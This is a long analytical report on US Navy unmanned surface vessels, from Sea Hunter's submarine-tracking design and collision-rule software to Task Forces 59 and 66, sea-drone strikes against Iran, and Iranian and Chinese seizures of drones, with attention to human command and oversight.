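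Repairs at sea were probably the hardest thing to give up. The ship had to complete long deployments with no human maintenance along the way, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010). A clogged fuel filter, which an engineer on a crewed ship can change in minutes, could end Sea Hunter's mission.

### Keeping hold of a submarine

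A ship can find a submarine by listening for it, but a submarine running on batteries makes little noise. The ship can also use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo that returns after four seconds comes from something three kilometres away. The pulse also reveals the ship that sent it. This puts a crew at risk if the submarine is armed with torpedoes, but ACTUV had no crew and was meant to be noticed.

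Different sensors worked at different distances. Raytheon supplied a medium-frequency hull sonar meant to search for, detect and track submarines without a human operator, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon to supply MS3 for ACTUV programme*. Closer in, two high-frequency sonars with overlapping coverage would refine the submarine's position, and magnetometers would detect the disturbance its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. At short range, a very high-frequency sonar would produce an acoustic image showing the submarine's make and model, New Atlas reported.

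When a ship loses contact with a submarine, the area it has to search grows quickly. A submarine moving at 8 knots may be anywhere within 4 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 50 square nautical miles. After two hours the area is about 800 square nautical miles. A ship that had to wait for instructions from shore would often start its search too late.

DARPA therefore designed the ship to operate largely on its own. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, a supervisor on shore would set broad objectives and monitor the ship over an intermittent link. Between communications with shore, the software would steer, operate the sensors and choose tactics based on what the submarine did.

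NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked on those tactics using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. According to JPL's *ACTUV*, one model covered trailing a submarine and another covered finding it again after losing it. In a simplified, invented example of the second, a lost submarine can flee either to deep water, where the ship's sonar would find it 80% of the time, or to noisy shallows, where the sonar would find it 40% of the time. The ship can search only one area. If the ship always searched deep water, the submarine would always choose the shallows. The ship does best by choosing at random, with a two-in-three chance of searching the shallows, which gives it a 27% chance of finding the submarine whichever way it went.

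This makes supervision harder. An officer who sees the ship heading for the shallows, where its sonar works half as well, may think the software has failed. He can't tell from one decision whether it has. He would need to see the odds the software was using, or a long record of its choices.

DARPA promised in 2016 that Sea Hunter would remain "under human supervision at all times". An intermittent link makes that promise hard to keep. While the link is up, the supervisor is on the loop, able to watch the ship and intervene, but when it drops the supervisor can do neither. At 12 knots, the ship travels 12 nautical miles during an hour-long gap. The only human control during such gaps comes from restrictions people set in advance, such as areas the ship must not enter.

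Little evidence has been published on how well the tracking works. Tucker (2015) reported that in six weeks of tests off Mississippi, a boat carrying the ACTUV software followed a target boat from one kilometre away. Some later accounts wrongly described the target as a submarine. Radar can detect a boat on the surface, so the test showed that the software could follow another vessel, but not that sonar could keep track of a quiet submarine trying to get away.

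### Collision rules in software

Every ship at sea, including warships, must obey the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which contain no exception for ships without a crew.

Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) wrote Sea Hunter's path planner, the software that picks the ship's course. According to NREC, the planner combines the mission's objectives, nautical charts and sensor data, and every course it computes must comply with COLREGs. To comply, a planner has to predict how close each nearby vessel will come, work out which rule applies, and discard the courses that break it.

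Suppose Sea Hunter is heading north at 12 knots. A freighter 8 nautical miles to the east and 6 to the north is heading west at 16 knots. In half an hour Sea Hunter will cover 6 miles and the freighter 8, so they will meet. Until then the freighter gets closer while its compass bearing from Sea Hunter stays at 053°. COLREGs treat an approaching vessel on a steady bearing as a collision risk.

The freighter is on Sea Hunter's starboard (right) side. Under Rule 15, Sea Hunter must therefore keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. If it turns 60° to starboard when the ships are 5 miles apart, the freighter crosses ahead of it and they come no closer than 2 miles. A 30° turn leaves 1 mile. If the software waits until the ships are 2 miles apart, even the 60° turn leaves only 0.8 miles. (These figures ignore the time the turn takes.)

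The rules ask for "early and substantial action" without saying how many miles or degrees that means, so a programmer has to choose numbers for what a mariner judges from experience. The choice also affects the mission. JPL expected surface boats to help submarines break free, and an opponent who knows that Sea Hunter gives way to traffic from starboard could use a few fishing boats crossing from that side to push it off the trail.

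If the freighter comes from the port (left) side instead, it must give way, and Sea Hunter must hold its course and speed. The software then has to judge whether the freighter is failing to act, because in that case the rules allow and eventually require Sea Hunter to manoeuvre as well. But if the vessel to port is a sailing boat, Sea Hunter normally has to give way. Mistaking one type of vessel for the other can make Sea Hunter do the opposite of what the rules require. In 2015 DARPA acknowledged that radar was poorly suited to telling a powered vessel from a sailing boat.

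The tests off Mississippi covered 100 scenarios and, according to Tucker, showed that the boat could do its job without breaking the rules. That is encouraging, but with only 100 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, even if the boat handled all of them correctly and they were independent and typical of real traffic. Leidos (2026) now claims more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of autonomous operation across all its vessels and software. This is much more experience, though a ship can sail a long way across open ocean without meeting another vessel. The number of close encounters and human interventions would be more informative.

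### A lookout "by sight and hearing"

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a ship with nobody aboard can do this.

The argument for sensors is that the rule places the duty on the vessel and does not say where the person must be. Its stated purpose is a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. Infrared cameras can see in the dark, microphones can pick up a foghorn, and neither is affected by fatigue. The argument against them is that sight and hearing are human senses, and the states that agreed the rules in 1972 had human lookouts in mind. Someone still has to interpret the images from a camera. Rule 2 also refers to the "ordinary practice of seamen", which is hard to apply when no seaman is involved.

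The wording seems to rule out relying on radar alone, because "as well as" makes radar an addition to sight and hearing. DARPA called radar a "90 percent solution" for detecting other ships, and in 2015 it asked industry for cameras, laser rangefinders and software that could recognise ships' lights and signal shapes. It wanted them to work at ranges from 4 to 15 kilometres. In the crossing example, where the ships close at 20 knots, the software has 24 minutes to respond if a camera identifies the freighter at 15 kilometres, but less than seven if the camera can identify it only at 4 kilometres.

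None of the three technical areas in DARPA's request covered sound. Hearing matters most in fog, when cameras work worst and ships sound their horns because nobody can see them.

There is a reasonable case that a ship complies with Rule 5 if a person, even one on shore, is monitoring its cameras and microphones. The case is much weaker when the link is down and only software receives the images, which ACTUV's designers expected to happen much of the time.

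The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. In 2025, its safety committee scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. IMO negotiators agreed that every autonomous ship must have a human master, who need not be aboard. The code is for cargo ships, and the safety convention it supplements exempts warships, so the code does not cover Sea Hunter or Seahawk. The US Navy still has to follow the COLREGs collision rules, but it decides for itself whether its software follows them well enough.

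### From experiment to carrier group

The Office of Naval Research took over Sea Hunter from DARPA in early 2018, and DARPA's *Sea Hunter transfers to Navy* counts the handover among the agency's successes. By then the Navy had ordered an improved sister ship, Seahawk. When Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021, one of its executives said the company had kept the hull form but reworked every mechanical and electrical system to run for months without maintenance (The Maritime Executive, *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*). Both ships took part in fleet exercises, and in 2023 they crossed to the western Pacific with two other unmanned ships.

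In January 2026 Captain Garrett Miller, whose command prepares unmanned vessels for the fleet, announced that Sea Hunter and Seahawk would no longer be experimental. He said both would deploy that year, Seahawk with a carrier strike group, and that the Navy would form three divisions to run its unmanned surface vessels, the journalist Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported. In February the Navy's senior surface warfare officer identified the carrier as the USS Theodore Roosevelt, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy to experiment with tailored force pairing with Theodore Roosevelt deployment* (2026). OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) reported that Seahawk formally passed to the operational fleet on 14 April.

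Training with the carrier group involved more human control than the word "autonomous" suggests. A Navy photograph taken five days after the handover shows a sailor steering Seahawk through a local remote-control system, according to its caption (Plummer, 2026, *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*). The destroyer USS Chafee also practised refuelling Seahawk from its stern. Leidos says Sea Hunter sailed autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego in connection with that year's RIMPAC exercise.

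The Roosevelt left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). *Where Are The Aircraft Carriers?* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) lists the group as deploying on 30 September, but The Maritime Executive gives 8 October. In mid-October the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, confirmed that a large unmanned vessel was with the group and said, "Imagine having more guns out there." He did not name the ship. Leidos had identified it as Seahawk in September, and a person familiar with the vessel later did the same. Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it, and the Navy has not disclosed what it carries now.

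Seahawk's most likely job is surveillance. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, expects it to do much of what a helicopter's sensors do, but for longer and further away. He also warns in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that the carrier is faster. If the carrier travels at 30 knots and Seahawk at an economical 12, the gap between them grows by 432 nautical miles a day. Lebanon24's *حاملات الطائرات تتبدّل في الشرق الأوسط.. ماذا تكشف خريطة الانتشار الأميركي؟* reports that the carrier reached the Middle East around 15 November. It names two crewed escorts that accompanied the carrier through the Strait of Malacca but does not mention Seahawk.

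### If the controlling ship is lost

Seahawk has a nearby commander when it sails with a carrier group, but an enemy may sink or cripple that commander's ship. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this problem in October 2026, and the Navy has not publicly answered it in detail.

Part of the problem is technical. Leidos says that Seahawk can switch to alternate communications paths when one fails, and can follow its waypoints without GPS. But working communications don't determine who has the authority to give Seahawk orders. Another ship in the group could take over, although its crew may be busy fighting for survival and may not know Seahawk's last orders. Operators at a station in San Diego would be safer but would know less about what was happening around the ship. Seahawk could also keep following its last order, which might no longer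 make sense, or withdraw to a meeting point, which would leave the group without its sensors just when it needed them.

The Navy needs to settle the order of succession before the ship sails. It should specify who takes over, how the software verifies that person's authority, and how long the software waits before it stops following old instructions. It should also set a rule for when the original commander's link comes back after someone else has taken control. Otherwise, two officers could send the ship conflicting orders, each believing he was in charge. For an unarmed ship, the likely harm is a lost sensor or a collision. If the Navy adds the guns Cao had in mind, the software should also hold fire until a confirmed successor takes over.

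The Navy had also not settled the wider command structure for its unmanned systems. Admiral Daryl Caudle, its top officer, said in February 2026 that he faced an "unmanned dilemma" over how to organise them, according to Breaking Defense. He has suggested a single commander for all of them. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research institute RAND, would rather leave them with the existing communities of ship, submarine and aircraft crews, so that more sailors get used to them. Martin's approach has an advantage if Seahawk's controlling ship is lost, because any crew that might take over Seahawk would need to have practised with it.

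### Trailing and nuclear deterrence

Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find and could fire back even after a surprise attack. Critics of persistent tracking worry that a state able to follow all of an opponent's missile submarines might hope to destroy them all at once. An opponent that only suspected this might launch early in a crisis or let submarine captains fire without further orders.

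DARPA intended ACTUV to track diesel-electric submarines. Most of these carry only conventional weapons, but North Korea has built one to carry nuclear missiles, and many analysts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons aboard its own.

Defenders of the programme can point to speed and range. Fortune (2016) reported that Sea Hunter reached 27 knots in tests, enough to keep up with any conventional submarine the Navy considers worth tracking. A diesel-electric submarine soon drains its batteries at high speed, but a nuclear-powered one, the type most major powers use for their missiles, can keep going for weeks. Sea Hunter's range is about 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, enough for 35 days at sea. As a rough rule, a ship's fuel use per mile grows with the square of its speed, so at 25 knots the range falls to about 2,300 nautical miles, and the ship has fuel for less than four days. However,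 running fast also makes a submarine louder, so other sensors may detect it.

The difficulty of tracking every submarine at once is a stronger defence. If a country has four missile submarines at sea and each tracker holds its target 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are tracked only about 66% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one is untracked, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. To track all four 99% of the time, each tracker would have to hold its target 99.75% of the time.

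Cost is less of an obstacle. Tracking four submarines would take twelve ships, three for each submarine (one following, one travelling and one in port), or $240 million at DARPA's target price. The US Navy had two ships of this type in 2026 and was testing designs for more. The threat to large fleets of nuclear-powered submarines therefore looks remote, but a country with only one or two diesel-electric missile boats has more reason to worry.

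Clashes are a more immediate danger. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, and an officer on the submarine later said its captain had ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready. A captain whose submarine an unmanned ship has pinged with sonar for days may also wonder whether an attack is coming. He might ram or sink the ship, reasoning that nobody would die. The lack of a crew could therefore make a clash easier to start but easier to forgive, and much would depend on whether the ship's owner treated the loss as an attack on a warship.

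A government that wanted to calm such a crisis might order its ships to break off every trail. The captain of a crewed destroyer could also back away on his own judgement. An unmanned ship on an intermittent link would keep following until the order got through, unless someone had programmed it to stop.

By August 2019 a shipyard in Jiujiang, China, had launched a trimaran that looks very much like Sea Hunter and is slightly longer, though it is unclear whether the Chinese navy paid for it. If China used such ships to follow submarines, American submarines could outrun them because they are all nuclear-powered, but Japan's and Taiwan's, which run on diesel and batteries, could not.

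## Task Forces 59 and 66: commanding a shared fleet of sensor boats

DARPA designed Sea Hunter to follow one submarine at a time. The US Fifth Fleet, based in Bahrain, instead needed to track ordinary vessels, from tankers to fishing dhows, across an area that ExecutiveGov (2026) puts at roughly 2.5 million square miles. In September 2021 the fleet set up Task Force 59 to do this with small unmanned boats and software. The fleet's commander, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, said the route from the Suez Canal around the Arabian Peninsula to the northern Gulf was 5,000 miles long, perhaps too far to cover with crewed ships, according to Marine Technology News' *Navy Establishing Unmanned Surface Vessel Fleet for Persistent ISR in Middle East* (2022).

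### Boats, software and partners

The task force worked from hubs in Bahrain and Jordan and used two kinds of boat. Slow boats, such as the wind-driven Saildrone Explorer, stayed out for months, and by July 2022 several had been at sea for 140 days. Fast boats, such as MARTAC's Devil Ray, could sprint towards a contact. The boats carried cameras and radar and formed a mesh network, in which each boat can relay the others' messages, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy’s Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability*. People watched the results in a Robotic Operations Center, where Canadian and British personnel worked beside Americans during a 2022 exercise, as a photograph in Naval News' *US Navy Highlights TF 59 Contributions to Fleet’s Unmanned Vision* (2023) shows.

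Captain Michael Brasseur, the task force's first commander, wanted software that would pick out "what's outside of the normal pattern of life" from all this data. Such software learns where vessels usually sail, how fast they go and where they stop, then flags departures from the pattern. A ship that stops in a traffic lane may be laying a mine or have a broken engine, so a person still has to check. Normal behaviour can also change quickly. In September 2026, American warships were escorting tankers through the Strait of Hormuz by day, after earlier passages at night, according to The Tribune's *US destroys two Iranian boats after bid to seize drone near Hormuz*. Software that had learned to expect night passages might flag every tanker in a daytime convoy.

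Eckstein (2022), in *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East*, reported a plan for a fleet of 20 American boats and 80 from partner navies. Cooper said the partners could choose their own boats, while the US Navy would provide the operating scheme. Control would also be divided between the US Navy and its partners, so no single officer could order the whole fleet to turn around.

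### The hours and the coverage

Cooper himself made the main claims about the network's size, reporting nearly 15,000 operating hours by July 2022 and more than 30,000 by January 2023, when he declared the task force fully operational. Thirty thousand hours over the 15 months since the task force began averages fewer than three boats at sea at any moment. A better test of the network would be how many suspicious vessels it found that crewed ships would have missed.

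Cooper also said that two unmanned boats and a crewed warship could form a radar barrier 100 miles wide, Naval News reported. This is plausible for large targets. The Earth's curve hides distant objects from a ship's radar, whose range in nautical miles is at most about

$$2.2\left(\sqrt{h_r}+\sqrt{h_t}\right)$$

where h_r and h_t are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. Suppose the boats carry their radars 5 metres above the water and the warship carries its radar at 25 metres. Against a freighter 10 metres high, each boat has a range of about 12 nautical miles in every direction and the warship about 18. Placed in a line, the three cover about 83 nautical miles, or 96 ordinary miles. Against a fishing boat that rises only one metre above the water, the barrier shrinks to 55 nautical miles.

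On the same assumptions, one boat can watch for freighters over about 590 square miles. Even if all 100 planned boats were at sea at once, they would cover a little over 2% of the fleet's area. The network could watch a strait or a harbour approach, but elsewhere somebody had to know roughly where to send the boats.

### Who can give a contractor's boat an order

The companies that built the boats can also run them. Under a contractor-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, the company keeps the boat and employs the people who launch, steer and repair it, while the navy pays for time at sea or for data. Saildrone has long sold voyages to scientific agencies this way. The arrangement suits a navy that wants to try equipment already on the market, as Task Force 59 did, without training crews for boats it may soon replace.

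The Navy has published little about the terms of Task Force 59's contracts. The table shows who is usually responsible for what under three kinds of arrangement.

| | Navy-operated boat | Contractor-operated boat | Partner's boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | Navy personnel | The company's pilots | The partner's personnel or its contractor |
| Who holds the data first | The Navy | The company, which delivers what the contract specifies | The partner |
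| Who may task the boat | The task force | The task force, within the contract's limits | The partner's navy |
| What a US officer can order directly | Any lawful change of course or mission | Changes that the contract allows, usually through the company's supervisor | Nothing, unless the partner has agreed to it |

US contracting rules generally stop officers from supervising a company's employees as if they were sailors, and only a contracting officer can change the contract. If a watch officer sees smoke 40 miles outside the area assigned to a contractor's boat, she can send a Navy boat at once. The company would probably agree to send its boat too, but she shouldn't have to call to find out. The contract needs to settle such cases in advance and, above all, give her a way to stop the contractor's boat immediately.

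If the company keeps the original recordings and delivers only selected images, an investigator may have to rely on the company for evidence about its own pilots. The Navy can avoid this by requiring the company to preserve the raw sensor data and every steering command for a fixed period.

### Sharing tracks of civilian ships

Large merchant ships must broadcast their identity and position by radio, but many fishing boats and dhows do not, so the unmanned boats' cameras add most to what navies know about small civilian craft and the people aboard them. Cooper wanted every partner and sensor to feed data into what he called a "digital ocean". A partner could use a track from it to rescue a drifting crew or catch smugglers, but could also use one to arrest a dissident leaving by boat without the US Navy ever finding out.

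Sharing also makes mistakes harder to correct. If software labels a dhow as a suspected smuggler and the task force passes the track to four navies, an analyst who later finds that the dhow was waiting for the tide has to correct all four copies. Fusion software can also mistake a relayed report for new evidence. Suppose only one camera saw a vessel, and its report multiplies the odds that the vessel is a threat by 90. If that report arrives through two partners and the software treats the two copies as independent, it multiplies the odds by 8,100.

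To prevent this, each track should include its original source, its time and a measure of its uncertainty. The partners would also need a record of who received each track and an agreement on how recipients may use it. Cooper's public account of the digital ocean described what partners would contribute, but not how they could use the data they received.

### Handing over a boat in mid-Atlantic

In 2025 the US Navy tested whether different headquarters could take turns commanding the same boat. Engineers launched a Lightfish, a small solar-powered boat, from a South Carolina boat ramp on 30 June and recovered it in Portugal on 9 September. *Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) reports that control passed between numbered fleets at least twice a day, so that a headquarters in working hours could take over from one where night was falling. Michael Grass, who led the project, described each transfer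 as "a change of command, and ownership, and oversight".

Over 71 days this comes to at least 142 handovers. If each had a 1% chance of leaving out something important, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure during the voyage would be 76%. A routine that works nearly every time is therefore not good enough. For responsibility to pass without a break, four things have to change hands:

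- Authority: the incoming officer must know that she is now in charge, and the outgoing officer that he no longer is. The boat should accept commands from only one of them.
- Orders: these include the mission, the areas the boat must avoid, any limits on what it may do, and what it should do if it loses contact.
- Status means the boat's position, course, fuel and faults, as well as nearby vessels and how well the communications link is working.
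- Logs should show every command, alert and handover, with the time and the name of the person responsible, so that an investigator can reconstruct who knew what.

On a US warship, the officer taking over the watch says "I relieve you" and the other replies "I stand relieved". The old officer remains responsible until the new one has spoken. Handing over a boat remotely needs the same rule, with the software recording the acceptance. Otherwise a dropped message can leave two headquarters each believing that the other is controlling the boat.

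The Lightfish was an easy test because it averaged only about 2 knots. If a fleet had taken an hour to notice that it was in charge, the boat would have travelled about two nautical miles in that time, compared with 35 for a boat moving at 35 knots. The project's engineers in Charleston also monitored the Lightfish around the clock, so every new watch had somebody to ask. This was sensible, but the fleets should have agreed which of them could overrule the engineers and whether the engineers could stop the boat on their own.

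### From detection to interception in Cameroon

Sixth Fleet, which covers Europe and Africa from its headquarters in Naples, established Task Force 66 in May 2024. According to *Lightfish Unmanned Vessel First Joint Maritime Launch* (Chairez, 2026), the task force had 22 USVs by February 2026 and expected more. It also keeps boats in host countries, ready for use. Chairez calls it "a fully uncrewed task force", but Lieutenant Alexander Varon, who works on its software, told Hagen that people underestimate "just how manned unmanned operations are".

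In May 2026 the task force combined sensing with interception during an exercise at Douala, Cameroon. Operators on shore used Lightfish to detect and identify vessels simulating threats, then sent faster boats, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), to intercept them, according to U.S. Sixth Fleet's *U.S., Cameroon Boost Maritime Security with Unmanned Systems During Obangame Express 2026* (2026).

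Separating the two jobs lets an officer check the Lightfish's images, and ask for another angle if needed, before sending the GARC. But the GARC is used for its speed, and the officer will feel pressure to decide before the target gets away. The exercise probably tested this decision less severely than a real patrol would, because its organisers had supplied the threats, whereas most of the odd-looking boats off a busy port will be fishing.

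When the interceptor arrives, it can follow a vessel, block its path or film it, but it has nobody aboard to inspect the cargo or explain the encounter to the vessel's crew. Cameroon's authorities would normally decide whether to stop a civilian vessel in the country's territorial waters. An American operator therefore needs to know before launching the interceptor whether a Cameroonian officer has approved the interception and who will board the vessel if it stops.

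### Rescue and attack in the Iran war

The war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, and in late March Task Force 59 began fielding a newer boat, Saronic's Corsair, in the region. The Corsair is 24 feet (about 7 metres) long, reaches 35 knots and can carry 1,000 pounds of equipment or explosives for more than 1,000 nautical miles.

At about 01:30 local time on 9 June, a US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. The two crew members climbed aboard a Task Force 59 Corsair drone boat, which took them to where a helicopter could hoist them up. The rescue took about two hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots*. Military officials said a person steered the boat remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Drone rescue highlights US Navy’s autonomous push*. In the same article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said the boats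 were being used for surveillance and were not necessarily equipped for rescues. Using the boat for a rescue carried little risk to anyone else, and an operator who made a mistake could try again.

On 12 July three Corsairs carrying explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it was the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat. Its video shows the boats exploding at a dock that appears to hold a small submarine, but the extent of the damage is unclear, according to CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time*. CENTCOM said that night's strikes degraded Iran's ability to attack shipping, but it also used aircraft, warships and aerial drones, so the boats' own contribution is unknown.

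Surveillance continued alongside these missions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in September to have hit a Saildrone, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). After US forces destroyed two boats that had tried to seize a Saildrone, CENTCOM said all its surface drones were accounted for, according to Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). CENTCOM's statement does not quite disprove the Guards' claim, because a damaged drone can still be accounted for.

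Joshua Tallis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, argues in Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) that USVs are still best at surveillance. He thinks there is not yet enough evidence of a meaningful change in how navies use them for strikes, and one attack on a dock is consistent with that view.

### Did the oversight follow the boats?

A defence official said that CENTCOM ran the Bandar Abbas attack directly, without Task Force 59 or the Navy in command, according to The Aviationist (2026). This suggests that the military did not simply let a surveillance unit start attacking targets. A joint command has staff who select targets and lawyers who review them, and it can compare using a boat with using a missile or an aircraft.

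But the separation was not complete. In December 2025 CENTCOM announced Task Force Scorpion Strike, a squadron for one-way attack drones. Two weeks later, USS Santa Barbara launched one of the squadron's aerial drones, which Task Force 59 operated, according to a photo caption in Seapower's *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force* (2026). People who ran the Navy's sensor network had therefore worked with a weapon seven months before the attack on Bandar Abbas. A later release, CENTCOM (2026), seems to credit Scorpion Strike with the sea-drone attack too, but its wording is imprecise.

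The footage includes a view from one of the Corsairs during its final approach. That boat then blew up, so it must have transmitted the pictures first, and somebody may have been watching them live. It is unknown whether that person could still have turned the boat away. The target was a dock, a fixed structure that planners could study for days before launch. If they chose the dock and the boats only had to navigate to it, the Corsairs would not count as autonomous weapon systems under the US definition, because their software did not select the target.

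A moving target would be much harder to check. A boat searching for an Iranian patrol craft among fishing boats would rely on the same kind of classification software that a sensor boat uses to flag a contact. A labeling error that only wastes an analyst's time during surveillance can kill a fishing crew during an attack, so an error rate that is acceptable for surveillance may be too high for an attack. The operators may also have to change, because US policy reserves combat for government personnel. A company's pilots can steer a camera boat under that policy, but they should not steer an explosive one into a target.

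Putting explosives in a boat should also trigger a weapons review, which an unarmed sensor boat does not need. CENTCOM did not describe one when it announced the July strike. The Navy had awarded Saronic a $392 million production contract in December 2025, about seven months before the attack. That is enough time to carefully review a boat aimed at a dock, but little time to test the same boat against moving targets in crowded water.

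The Navy's *Fighting Instructions*, issued in February 2026, introduce "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which define what a crewed or unmanned unit may do independently. Admiral Caudle said the level would depend partly on how well a unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters, according to Military Times. Those are reasonable tests of ability, but the level should also depend on the consequences of a unit's mistakes. A commander has good reason to give a Corsair carrying a bomb much less freedom than one carrying a camera, even though the two may sense equally well.

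In August 2026 Cooper, by then the head of CENTCOM, announced Task Force Falcon Strike, in which regional partners will help operate attack drones above, on and below the sea. Under the plan for the sensor boats, partners chose their own equipment and controlled their own share of the fleet. If Falcon Strike works the same way, one navy's camera boat could find a target for another navy's attack boat, with each navy following its own government's rules of engagement. The partners would have to agree beforehand which officer confirms the target and which government is responsible if a fishing boat is attacked by mistake.

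## Seized at sea: legal status and the use of force to protect unmanned vessels

In August 2022, an Iranian ship began towing away a sensor boat belonging to Task Force 59, which the US Fifth Fleet had set up almost a year earlier. Three days later, an Iranian frigate lifted two more out of the Red Sea. The US Navy recovered all three without firing a shot. The captains who went after them had to decide how forcefully to confront another country's navy over unmanned boats.

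### A tow line in the Gulf

The first boat was a 23-foot (7-metre) Saildrone Explorer. According to the U.S. Navy (2022), Fifth Fleet saw the Shahid Baziar, a support ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, towing it at about 11 p.m. on 29 August. The nearby patrol ship USS Thunderbolt responded at once, and a helicopter took off from Bahrain. About four hours later, the Iranians disconnected the towline and left.

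Commander Tim Hawkins, the fleet's spokesman, told Breaking Defense (2022) that the Thunderbolt had radioed the Iranians several times and that the ship and helicopter had stayed in the area. He told the Associated Press that the Navy had "every intention to take action if necessary", according to Conservative Daily News' *Iranian Warship Attempts To Seize US Sea Drone*.

The Guards said the boat had lost its navigation link and that they had towed it to keep the route safe for merchant ships and tankers. According to IRNA's *IRGC Releases Details of Seizing, Letting Go US Sea Drone* (2022), they released it once they were sure it did not threaten Iran's security. The video of the tow published by the US military cannot establish whether the link had failed, which the boat's log would show.

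### Two boats under tarpaulins

At about 2 p.m. on 1 September, Fifth Fleet detected the Iranian frigate Jamaran approaching two Saildrones in the southern Red Sea and removing them from the water. The U.S. Navy (2022) said the boats were at least four nautical miles from the nearest shipping lane and had operated in the area for more than 200 days without incident. Two destroyers, USS Nitze and USS Delbert D. Black, headed for the Jamaran, and each launched a helicopter.

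The Nitze's helicopter crew saw the boats on the frigate's deck. As the helicopter came closer, Iranian sailors threw tarpaulins over the boats, a US defence official said in Defense One's *Iran Tries To Steal More Drone Boats In Mideast Waters* (2022). Stewart (2022) reported in *Iran initially denied having seized U.S. sea drones, U.S. official says* that the Iranians denied having any American property. Eventually they said their headquarters had told them to return the boats but they wanted to wait for daylight. They released the boats at 8 a.m., 18 hours after taking them.

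Iran's navy said it had acted to prevent a collision. Tasnim's *Iran Navy Destroyer Seizes US Maritime Drones in Red Sea* reports that the Jamaran asked the Americans to change the boats' course, met the boats again, and seized them after several calls went unheeded. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran briefly seizes 2 US drones in Red Sea amid tensions* (2022), state television called the boats "abandoned" but also said the Jamaran had warned an American destroyer twice before seizing them. If it did give those warnings, the captain knew whose boats they were. The tarpaulins and the denial fit a theft better than a safety operation, though both details come from anonymous US officials, perhaps the same one.

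Both boats came back without their cameras. Al-Monitor's *Cameras missing from US Navy drones briefly seized by Iran, Pentagon says* (2022) reports that the Pentagon did not know whether the Iranians had taken them or they had come loose as the boats were hauled aboard. The Iran Primer notes that such cameras are sold commercially and store no classified material, so Iran probably learned little from them. Their loss could matter more to an investigator, because the cameras may hold the best record of the seizure unless the boat has already transmitted its last pictures.

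The dispute continued after the boats were returned. Crisis Group reports that on 4 September Iran's chief of staff, Mohammad Bagheri, said Iranian vessels "will not tolerate" such craft in their routes and would act against them in the same way.

### A glider off Subic Bay

In December 2016, USNS Bowditch, an unarmed survey ship, was recovering two American underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them, according to Cronk in *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The Bowditch asked for it back by radio. The Chinese ship acknowledged the call but ignored the request, the Pentagon said in a statement carried by Small Wars Journal.

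The glider measured salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, which help a navy predict its sonar's range. China's defence ministry said its sailors had removed an "unidentified object" to protect passing ships and had returned it after confirming that it was American, according to The Diplomat's *US China Underwater Drone Incident Legal Grey Areas* (2017). This account is hard to believe because the Bowditch had already identified the owner by radio. A US official also said the glider was clearly marked in English, according to Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016).

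China did not claim authority over the waters where it seized the U.S. Navy's glider, according to *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017). In *The Nonexistent Legal Basis for China's Seizure of the U.S. Navy's Drone* (2016), the law professor Ku found no plausible legal basis for the seizure. In *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* (2016), the China specialist Fravel called it a purely political act. China handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin on 19 December, four days after taking it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

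China and Iran both said they acted to keep shipping safe, and both returned what they took. Iran did so within hours, with American warships alongside, while China kept the glider for four days after taking it from an unarmed ship. The warships may explain Iran's faster return, but three seizures by two governments are too few to show it.

### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) contains the main rules on the status of ships. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, although the US follows its navigation rules as a matter of policy, according to Popular Science's *Iran grabbed two of the Navy’s Saildrones earlier this month. Why?*. Article 29 sets four conditions for a warship:

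- It is a ship.
- It belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality.
- An officer commissioned by the government commands it.
- It is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

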